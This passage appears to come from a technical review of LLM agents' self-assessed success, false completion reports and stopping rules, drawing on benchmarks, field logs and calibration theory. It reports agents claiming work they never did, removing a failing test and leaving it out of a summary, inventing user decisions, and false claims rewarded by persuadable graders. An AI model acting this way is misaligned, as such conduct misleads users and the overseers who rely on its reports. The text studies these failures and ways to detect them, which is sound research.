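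| Mathematics | Calibrated reward | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error for HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, it still gave the lowest error in each group, but the error was seven times as large as on familiar ones for HotpotQA and two and a half times as large for mathematics. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors on unfamiliar tasks often remain high. Their model could also give high probabilities to several contradictory answers to the same question. The HotpotQA model still ranked answers about as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, and in 2022 the trivia-trained model had done the same with arithmetic problems. The classifier trained on mathematics was best at ranking familiar answers but did little better than chance on unfamiliar ones.

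Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its chance of eventual success at each step of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The training reward compared each forecast with the final outcome of that attempt. Four versions of the reward reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate.

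Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts because failed attempts have more steps. Forecasts from the first three steps also ranked outcomes better, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the ranking did not improve in ALFWorld, so the agent there had learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts were going wrong.

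In a second text game, TextWorld, training did improve the ranking of attempts at the same task during the first few steps, but not over whole attempts. Hathidara retrained the agent in that game, so the result shows that the method works in two environments but doesn't show that forecasts learned in one carry over to the other.

An agent can seem to foresee failure in a test when its forecasts merely fall as the attempt gets longer. In recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained forecasts in two of three environments.

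### Unfamiliar tasks and hard tasks

Few studies directly vary how familiar the tasks are to the agent. Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. measured overconfidence on coding tasks but did not compare familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. SWE-bench Pro may be less familiar to a model than simpler benchmarks are, but it is also much harder. An agent that always forecasts a 70% chance of success will look more overconfident on any harder set of tasks, familiar or not.

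Kadavath et al. and Damani et al. did change the kind of task, but the difficulty changed too. The model that Damani et al. trained on mathematics with the calibrated reward answered 72.7% of familiar questions correctly and 50.9% of unfamiliar ones. If its average forecast had stayed at 73%, the fall in accuracy alone would have produced a calibration error of at least 0.22, close to the 0.25 they measured. The HotpotQA model's accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 56.2%, which leaves most of its calibration error of 0.21 unexplained. But its results on unfamiliar questions are averaged over both easy and very hard datasets, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the rest.

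A cleaner test would compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks on which the agent succeeds equally often. For example, an agent might repair 40% of the faults in repositories like those in its training data and 40% of the faults in very different ones. If its forecasts average 45% for the familiar group and 70% for the other, difficulty cannot explain the gap. The test with biological hypotheses described earlier comes close to this design, since half the hypotheses in every domain were true, but the models judged claims about biology and not their own chances of success. Outside researchers seldom know what a commercial agent's training data contain, so they would need a substitute for unfamiliarity, such as whether a repository was written after the training data were collected.

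## Reports that a task is finished when it is not

When an agent reports that a task is finished, it is in effect estimating its chance of success at 100%, and it usually stops working as a result. The report is a false completion if the state of the agent's environment shows that the task is not finished. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) recounts a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

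Quite different things can lie behind such a report. Suppose a coding agent says it has repaired a login page, but users still cannot log in. There are four possible explanations:

1. The agent believed it had succeeded. It ran a suitable test, which passed for a misleading reason, such as an old copy of the page in the browser's memory.
2. It never checked. It changed the code and assumed that the change worked.
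3. It checked against its own misreading of the task. The user meant the mobile app, and the agent tested the website.
4. It knew and misreported. It saw the test fail and claimed success anyway.

These cases overlap, since an agent that never checked its work may also believe it succeeded. The record of the agent's commands usually shows whether it ran a test and what the test covered. It is much harder to establish what the agent believed. The best evidence is a conflict between the reasoning it wrote while working and what it then told the user. Finding no conflict proves little, because a model may not write down everything that affects its report.

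The right remedy depends on why the agent wrongly reports that it has finished. Requiring a test would help with an agent that never checks its work, but not with one that bases the test on its own misreading of the task or ignores the result.

### Customer-service and app-use tasks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the final state of a database. Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A program checks whether the database ends up as the task required. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for certain phrases. The message counted as a false success if it claimed success ("successfully", "all set") and did not admit failure or hand the customer over to a human. In a check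 of 200 failed runs, human labels agreed with the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

A second set of runs comes from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording.

| Setting | Failed runs | Reported as success | Admitted as failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
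| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| App use | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also see and change the state of the system, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can. This suggests that having a second party who can see the state reduces false claims. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only tau2-bench domain where the customer has this access, it has only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the reason is unclear. A customer who says that the phone still doesn't work corrects an agent's mistaken belief, but might also deter an agent that would otherwise misreport.

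The app-use figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent made no claim, as well as two agent designs that report success whenever they finish, so it is not the share of all failures. It is also a poor guide to current agents because the models tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are older than those in the customer-service runs.

Advani's method mostly can't separate the four explanations, because it only compares the final claim with the final state. Two details favour a missing check as the explanation in some runs. First, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, reported 79% of its customer-service failures as successes, the highest share of any model, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2. In those runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking the database. Second, in the typical false success in the app-use runs, the agent sent a long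 series of commands that read data and none that changed anything, then claimed success. If an agent was supposed to place an order and never sent the command, a faulty test result doesn't explain its claim. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried the same change several times.

Agents also reported a larger share of their failures as successes on easier app-use tasks, with 88.2% at the lowest level of difficulty and 70.1% at the highest. On the easy tasks, they sent 23 commands on average before a false claim and 37 before an admission of failure.

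### Detecting false success

Developers often ask another language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani tried five judges with several prompts on a sample of the customer-service runs. None separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. Giving a judge the full task specification, which the agent never had, did not help.

The judges relied heavily on tone. They rated failed runs that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than failed runs in which the agent admitted the problem. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they too are behind current models.

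Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 for judges on the app-use runs, but this is a poor measure of their ability. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the agent had failed in every run in that test. A perfect judge would have rated every run a failure and scored about 0.5.

A far simpler detector did better on the customer-service runs. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learns which distinguish false successes from real ones. On tasks not in its training data, versions of this detector had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85. A developer who reviews the 10% of runs that the detector ranks as most suspicious will catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the flagged runs will be false alarms.

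Like many of the success estimates described earlier, the detector performs worse in a new domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69 because it had learned the vocabulary of one domain. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each type from the new domain, its AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. The detector also depends on how agents write. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

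A newer judge that answers a narrower question does much better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra split a coding agent's report into separate claims and compare each one with the record of the agent's work. On 2,356 claims from real sessions, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When they asked the same model just to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The results are not directly comparable with Advani's because the data, models and measure all differ. The team that designed the method also labelled the claims. A judge that compares a report with the record also can't detect a failure that left no trace there, as may happen when a patch breaks something that nobody tested.

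### Claims about work that the agent never did

An agent's report of its work can be false even when the result is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents did the work they said they did, regardless of the quality of the result. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review in one of five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so every task is feasible. The prompts don't pressure the agent to claim success, and they include a request to describe how it scoped its review.

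Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models, with 20 runs per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as covered if the agent or one of its subagents saw even one line that appears only in that file.

By this lenient standard, 67.9% of the runs were still incomplete. At the end of these 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 409, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes misleading. These made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

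An agent could skip a file that has nothing wrong with it, claim to have read it, and still deliver a correct review. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario to see how often agents that made false claims had missed something important. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete. The scenarios may explain part of these differences. For example, agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

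OverclaimBench can rule out one of the four explanations, a misleading test result, for most false claims of a complete review, because the agent's own context shows which files it opened. Misreading the task is also a poor explanation for an explicit claim to have read everything, although it could explain some omissions, since an agent that thought a selective review was enough might see no gap to mention. The two remaining explanations are that the agent lost track of its work and didn't check, or that it knew the review was incomplete. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these, and Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent.

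An agent that delegates work may honestly pass on a subagent's false report. In a further experiment with six models, agents instructed to use subagents produced more complete reviews. But 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

### Real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed logs from 20,574 sessions of real work and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent overall, but the share that involved a false report rose. In 48% of the episodes with a false report, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log.

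Yang and colleagues looked more closely at 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded. Their cases are the best evidence for agents that check the wrong thing:

- An agent tested a plug-in with a simulated client, which took 19 milliseconds, and reported that it should start normally. The program hung on the user's next attempt.
- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request was unchanged.
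- An agent announced that a fix was running in production and healthy. The health check had examined the previous version.

In each case the agent really ran the check and got a good result, but that result did not establish what the user needed to know. An honest mistake seems more likely, but the transcripts don't rule out that an agent knew this. These cases also don't show how common each explanation is, because the sample contains only claims that a user noticed and the agent admitted. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2%. That figure includes errors unrelated to completion, such as a wrong file count.

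*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Zhang (2026) for the research organization Transluce, is the study that comes closest to identifying knowing misreports. Zhang used a language model to check 8,600 real sessions for overselling, which means that the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection that Yang and colleagues also used, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. The model flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's.

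Overselling is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. The judge could read the agent's reasoning where the log contained it, which sometimes shows what the agent knew. In one session, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then wrote in its summary that it had converted the integration tests, and the quoted part of the summary doesn't mention the deleted test.

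A severe rating does not always mean that the agent knew its claim was false. The instructions reproduced in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* exclude claims that the agent had some reason to believe, such as one based on a misread test summary, but they count invented content as flagrant even if nothing shows what the agent believed. In one of their examples, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. After each one, the agent's reasoning stated that the user had made a particular choice. The agent then recorded these invented choices as the user's decisions, so its private reasoning contained the same false claims as its report.

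### Why the rates differ so much

A field rate of about 2% is far below benchmark rates of 45% to 80%, but the studies count different things out of different totals.

| What the study counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported as success | Failed airline and retail runs | 45–47% |
| Failures reported as success | All customer-service runs | 6% |
| Misleading reports | Incomplete file reviews | 80% |
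| Misleading reports | All file reviews | 55% |
| Reports with a false or unsupported claim | Sampled SWE-chat reports | 37% |
| Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 35% |
| Any overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 6% |
| Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The benchmark studies emphasize the share of failures that agents misreport. Most customer-service runs succeeded, so Advani's 616 false successes are 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. The 2% rate is a share of all sessions, including the many in which the agent had no failure to misreport.

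The severity threshold affects the rate even more. When Transluce counted overselling of any severity, the rate in the SWE-chat sessions rose from 1.8% to 34.7%. This is close to the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found in reports from the same collection, although the two definitions differ.

The choice of tasks explains some of the remaining difference in rates. Smyth and colleagues designed long, tedious reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates don't apply to everyday work. The field rates may be too low, because Zhang's judge had difficulty with lies of omission, which can only be detected by checking the whole session, and it rated a case as severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence.

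None of these rates is the chance that a given report of success is false, which is what a user wants to know. Let $s$ be the agent's success rate and $f$ the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports every real success, the share of its success reports that are false is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,f}{s + (1-s)\,f}.$$

In Advani's retail runs, the agents succeeded 78% of the time ($s = 0.78$) and reported success on 47% of their failures ($f = 0.47$), so about 12% of their success reports were false. If the same agents moved to harder tasks and succeeded only 30% of the time, with $f$ unchanged, 52% of their success reports would be false. A user who has learned to trust an agent on familiar work can therefore be badly misled on unfamiliar work, even if the agent misreports the same share of its failures.

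### A robot that reports its own success

A false report can also mislead the agent that made it. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot in a two-room home. The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. In a second task, it had to swap the mug and the cube, which required finding a temporary place for one of them because it could hold only one object at a time. The agent ended each task by reporting success or failure, and Shaji and colleagues compared its report with the actual positions of the objects.

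All four models usually completed the first task. On the swap, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44% of its attempts, Qwen3 Coder in 66%, DeepSeek V3.1 in 76% and Claude Sonnet 4 in all 16. DeepSeek reported success every time, so it was wrong in about 75 of its 306 attempts. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success in some of their failed attempts.

Shaji and colleagues describe these reports as the models' beliefs. This interpretation is natural because the robot had no obvious reason to deceive anyone, but we cannot confirm it by comparing the report with the positions of the objects. Nor can we tell from that comparison whether the robot looked at the room again before it reported. Some failures do suggest that the model formed a belief without checking. In these, the model would not start a task, even after ten requests, because it took the task to be already complete.

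The robot stored its reports in a memory that it could search before later attempts, and each entry included the agent's own judgment of whether it had succeeded. A failed swap labelled as a success could then serve as an example for the next one. Qwen3 Coder's success rate on the swap fell slightly as memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect wrong labels were the reason. The rates for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek rose slightly, so the overall effect of memory on success was inconclusive. Shaji and colleagues suggest having a person or a separate model verify each outcome before the robot stores it.

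### What developers disclose

Developers acknowledge the problem. According to Nolan, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to modify code that did not exist. Smyth and colleagues cite more recent examples from system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's behaviour and test results. Anthropic includes a score for false completion claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and reports in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

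Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that it more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. This shows that a model can knowingly misreport when a developer's instructions call for it, but it is not evidence that the model does so in ordinary reports, where nobody has asked it to.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports of completion, though they tested neither. First, if a grader sees only the agent's report, or is easily persuaded by it, a convincing report earns the same reward as finished work. Second, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have always occurred together, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun, so training could not favour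 one over the other. An agent that had learned to make the claim would behave well until it met a long or difficult task.

OpenAI's account of an earlier model, o3, supports the explanation based on graders. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may still have helped, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. OverclaimBench also contains only feasible tasks, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

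## Deciding when to stop on an unreliable estimate

When an agent thinks it may have finished, it can declare the task done, hand it over to a person, or keep working. A stopping rule is the condition under which it ends its work and declares the task done. Leaving further work aside for now, let $p$ be the probability that the work is right, $h$ the cost of a hand-over and $L$ the cost of a false completion. Declaring has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$, so the agent should declare if

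$$(1-p)\,L < h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{h}{L}.$$

If a false completion is twice as bad as a hand-over, an agent should declare a task complete only when its chance of success is above 50%. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% worked. An agent that believes the 73% estimate would declare the patches complete, because it expects that to be only 0.54 times as bad as handing them over. At the true success rate, declaring them complete is 1.3 times as bad, so the agent would do better to hand over every patch.

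An overestimate does harm here only if the threshold for declaring the task complete lies between the true chance of success, 35%, and the agent's estimate, 73%. That happens when a false completion is between about 1.5 and 3.7 times as bad as a hand-over. If it is less bad than that, declaring completion is right even at 35%, and if it is worse, the agent hands over even at 73%.

If the forecasts were recalibrated to about 35%, the agent would hand over every task, a loss of one hand-over per task. If it knew exactly which patches work, it would hand over only the failures, and the loss would fall to 0.65. The reviews can achieve little of that reduction because their AUROC is 0.58, only slightly better than chance at telling working patches from failures.

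Wang, Wang and Wu report in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) that many agent frameworks use signals from the model to help decide whether to continue a run. In one of their examples, a model had to fix a phone's data connection so that it reached at least 200 Mbps. The model measured 27.5 Mbps and then called the function that ends the run.

### Retrying until a check passes

An agent whose work fails a check can try again until something passes. Suppose each try is right with probability $q$, the check passes a share $\tau$ of right work and a share $f$ of wrong work, and the tries are independent. A try then passes with probability $s = \tau q + f(1-q)$. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that the agent ends up with right work within $N$ tries:

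$$\frac{\tau q}{s}\,\big[1-(1-s)^N\big].$$

The bracket is the chance that anything passes, and the fraction is the share of passing work that is right. With $q = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, 18% of tries are right and pass, and 16% are wrong and pass, so 53% of accepted work is right. More tries make a pass more likely, but the share of accepted work that is right stays the same. A single try has a 16% chance of ending in a false completion, and allowing up to ten tries raises this to 46%.

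On a task the agent cannot do, every pass is a mistake. If each try has a 20% chance of passing, ten independent tries produce at least one mistaken pass with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

Real workloads contain both kinds of task. Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of its tries at half the tasks and never succeeds at the other half, so that the average is still 20%. With the same check, the meaning of a pass depends on how many tries came before it:

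| The check first passes on try | Chance that the work is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 4% |

Each failed try is evidence that the agent cannot do the task. With a threshold of 50%, this agent should accept the result if its first try passes and hand the task over if it fails.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real code. Models wrote short Python programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmarks' original tests served as the check, and much larger sets of tests showed which passing programs were correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

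False passes became more common with more tries, because the models solved the easy problems early and kept retrying the hard ones. To find the best limit on tries, Stroebl and colleagues scored a right program at 1 point and giving up at 0, and subtracted points for a wrong program that passed. A penalty of 4 points makes a false completion five times as bad as a hand-over, relative to a right program, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. At that penalty, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computation was free, and with a high enough penalty it was best not to try at all.

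These models are old, and false passes rose much more gradually for some than for others. But the ceiling on accuracy applies to any check that sometimes passes wrong work. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too much of their code that passed was wrong.

A check can be less reliable with a stronger model. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for the weaker Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weak models' passing code is more often wrong. Suppose all correct code passes, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. About 12% of the weak model's passing code is then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to detect. On harder tasks the strong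 model makes more mistakes, and the check still misses nearly a third of them.

Repeating a check helps only if its mistakes vary from one call to the next. A third of the wrong MATH500 answers in Iyengar's data were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of making one call, gained almost nothing on MATH500. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of right answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes varied more, using nine calls cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

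### Whether the case for pessimism carries over

Pessimism protects an offline agent from actions that look good only because of an error in their estimates. To apply the same reasoning to stopping, four premises have to hold:

1. A success estimate is a value.
2. Stopping selects high estimates.
3. Errors grow in unfamiliar states.
4. The agent can compute a usable lower bound.

A success estimate for the whole task is a value, as explained earlier, but a score that only judges whether each step is sound is not. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated estimates for steps are not enough to give a calibrated estimate for the run. Suppose a run has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, 60% of runs succeed. If the errors at every step fall in the same runs, 95% succeed,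 and if no run contains more than one error, only 50% do. If a rule stops when every step looks 95% certain, the actual success rate could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

The retry calculation and the code that Stroebl and colleagues tested are strong evidence that stopping selects high estimates. Stopping also makes an overestimate harder to correct than an underestimate, because an agent that overrates a broken patch ends the run before it can find the error. If it underrates a finished patch, it keeps working and may discover that the patch was fine. Offline agents have a similar problem with overestimates, because they never try the actions they overrate.

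Selection does no harm if the estimate already takes it into account. In the example with two kinds of task, an agent that knew the success rates and counted its tries would estimate a 4% chance of success after a pass on the tenth try. A reviewer who sees only the final patch cannot make this adjustment.

The evidence that errors grow in unfamiliar states is mixed. Critics often misjudge untried actions, and the step grader that Park and colleagues tested overestimated more on unfamiliar problems, but those problems were also harder. Estimates can also be too low, as with Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model. Using a lower bound would make an agent that underestimates itself hand over even more work it had done correctly.

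The weakest premise is that a usable lower bound exists. A finished patch either works or does not, so the bound has to be on the success rate among similar patches. The repair in the earlier example succeeded 600 times in 1,000, which gave a lower bound of 56%, above the 50% threshold. With the same success rate but only 100 records, the bound is 48%, so the agent should hand over. In a new repository that may not resemble the old ones, the safe bound is again 0.

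Simple substitutes for a bound have not worked well. For example, in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, taking the lower of an agent's forecasts from before and after the work still gave poorly calibrated estimates. Raising the threshold does not help much when failures also get high ratings. In the same tests, ordinary reviews gave 72% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, and reviews that looked for bugs first gave 45% that rating. If an agent used the ordinary review as its check, with a 70% threshold, and its tries were independent, two tries at an impossible task would produce at least one pass 92% of the time.

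Park and colleagues' learned 10% quantile comes closer to a real bound, but it fell so far on unfamiliar problems that a stopping rule based on it would hand over nearly every problem. That may be right for solvers that rarely succeed, but it doesn't help find the few correct answers.

Pessimism suits stopping better than offline learning in one respect, because an agent that can hand over has an option whose expected loss is roughly known, while an offline agent may have no well-understood action to fall back on. If the agent's lower bound on its chance of success is valid, declaring success only when the bound exceeds the threshold gives a lower expected loss than handing over. A valid bound that is too low only causes unnecessary hand-overs.

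### Pessimistic selection among answers

An agent can also apply pessimism when it chooses which of several answers to submit. The usual method, best-of-$N$, picks the answer that a grader scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that its regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, for rewards between 0 and 1. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the grader's mean squared error on the model's own answers, and $C$ measures how well those answers cover good ones. If the goal is a right answer and the model gives one 5% of the time, $C$ is 20. Sampling more answers reduces the first term because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but it increases the second because an answer that fools the grader is too. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the harm really does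 grow in this way.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and score 0.9, nearly all the others are wrong and score 0.2, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores 1. The chance of sampling a misleading answer, and therefore picking it, is 1% with best-of-10 and 63% with best-of-1,000.

Huang and colleagues' alternative limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection. It gives each answer $y$ with score $\hat r(y)$ the weight

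$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pessimism and the cutoff $\lambda$ makes the average weight 1. It then picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. In the example, $\beta = 0.2$ gives a cutoff of about 0.24. Right answers get a weight of 3.3 and misleading ones 3.8. Because the misleading answers are so rare, the method picks one only 0.4% of the time, however many answers it samples.

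With the best $\beta$, the regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and no method can guarantee a better rate. But the best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown and change on an unfamiliar task.

The pessimistic method's measured gains were uneven. With 8,192 answers per problem and a weak grader, best-of-$N$ lowered a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with giving a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With better graders, the two methods often did about equally well, even though Huang and colleagues had tuned $\beta$ for the best result.

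Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network to reproduce the grader's internal activity on typical answers, and use its error on a new answer as the penalty. They trained this network only on answers to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, then used it on that set and two others. The table gives the accuracy of the answer picked from 512.

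| Problems | Grader alone | Grader with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (familiar) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets. On the two unfamiliar ones, it worked best when Yu and colleagues ignored the grader and chose the most typical answer. Part of the gain may come from formatting, since the penalty favours answers that follow the required format, and in one example the answer the grader scored highest did not. Even the best method chose a wrong answer on 78% of the BigBench-Hard problems, so its choice was still not safe to declare.

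Both methods always return an answer, even if none is right. On a task the model cannot do, $C$ is infinite, so Huang and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing. A stopping rule still needs an estimate of whether the chosen answer is good enough.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming anything about how the estimates arise. For a stopping rule, a developer could collect the ratings of 99 failed patches and set the threshold at the 90th lowest. If a new failed patch comes from the same source, its rating is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 99, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

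This limits the share of failures that the agent declares done, but a user cares more about the share of work declared done that fails. Suppose 35% of patches work and the ratings are so uninformative that only 15% of the working ones exceed the threshold. Then just 45% of the patches above the threshold work, so with a threshold probability of 50% the agent should still hand them over. The guarantee holds, but it isn't useful because the ratings don't separate good patches from bad ones well enough.

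Retrying weakens the guarantee further. If ten failed tries each have an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one will exceed it 65% of the time. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a method that has several models debate a question. The method's guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance, but not if the system uses the results to decide when to stop. A simple correction is to allow each of the ten tries a 1% error rate. In the example, a patch would then have to be rated higher than all 99 failures.

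The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could be swapped without changing their joint probabilities. A harder repository violates this, and a change in what the agent reads can too. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a model calibrated while answering alone, so that its set of candidate answers contains the right one 90% of the time. When the model then reads unanimous wrong answers from other agents, the figure falls to 74%. An agent that reads its own earlier claims or a subagent's report could have a similar problem, though the experiment did not test this.

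Some methods give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures this resemblance by comparing prompts. It needs enough prompts from the new domain, but not their answers. When the shift is severe, it may return larger sets of candidate answers. Similarly, a stopping rule would hand over more often. Reweighting by prompt would not fix the failure with other agents' answers, because the question stays the same in that case.

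### Checking the state of the environment

A better check lowers $f$, the share of wrong work that passes. If $f$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02 in the first retry example, the share of accepted work that is right rises from 53% to 92%. On a task the agent cannot do, the chance of a pass within ten tries falls from 89% to 18%. A program that inspects the files, database or test results can often be this strict, because it does not depend on how convincing the agent's report sounds.

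*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) presents a rule of this kind for questions that an agent answers from tool results. Before the run, a trusted list specifies the answers the task requires and the people, places and dates they must cover. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links each answer to recorded tool results. A program checks that those results exist, came from successful calls and cover the right subject, then recalculates the answer from them. If any check fails, the agent must continue.

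Liu compared this rule with a controller that used a simpler completion check, and with a language model that read the whole record. Some runs began with the work unfinished, and others with it finished.

| Stopping rule | Unsupported stops from unfinished work | Finished work wrongly continued | Supported completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model as critic | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
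| Certificate | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

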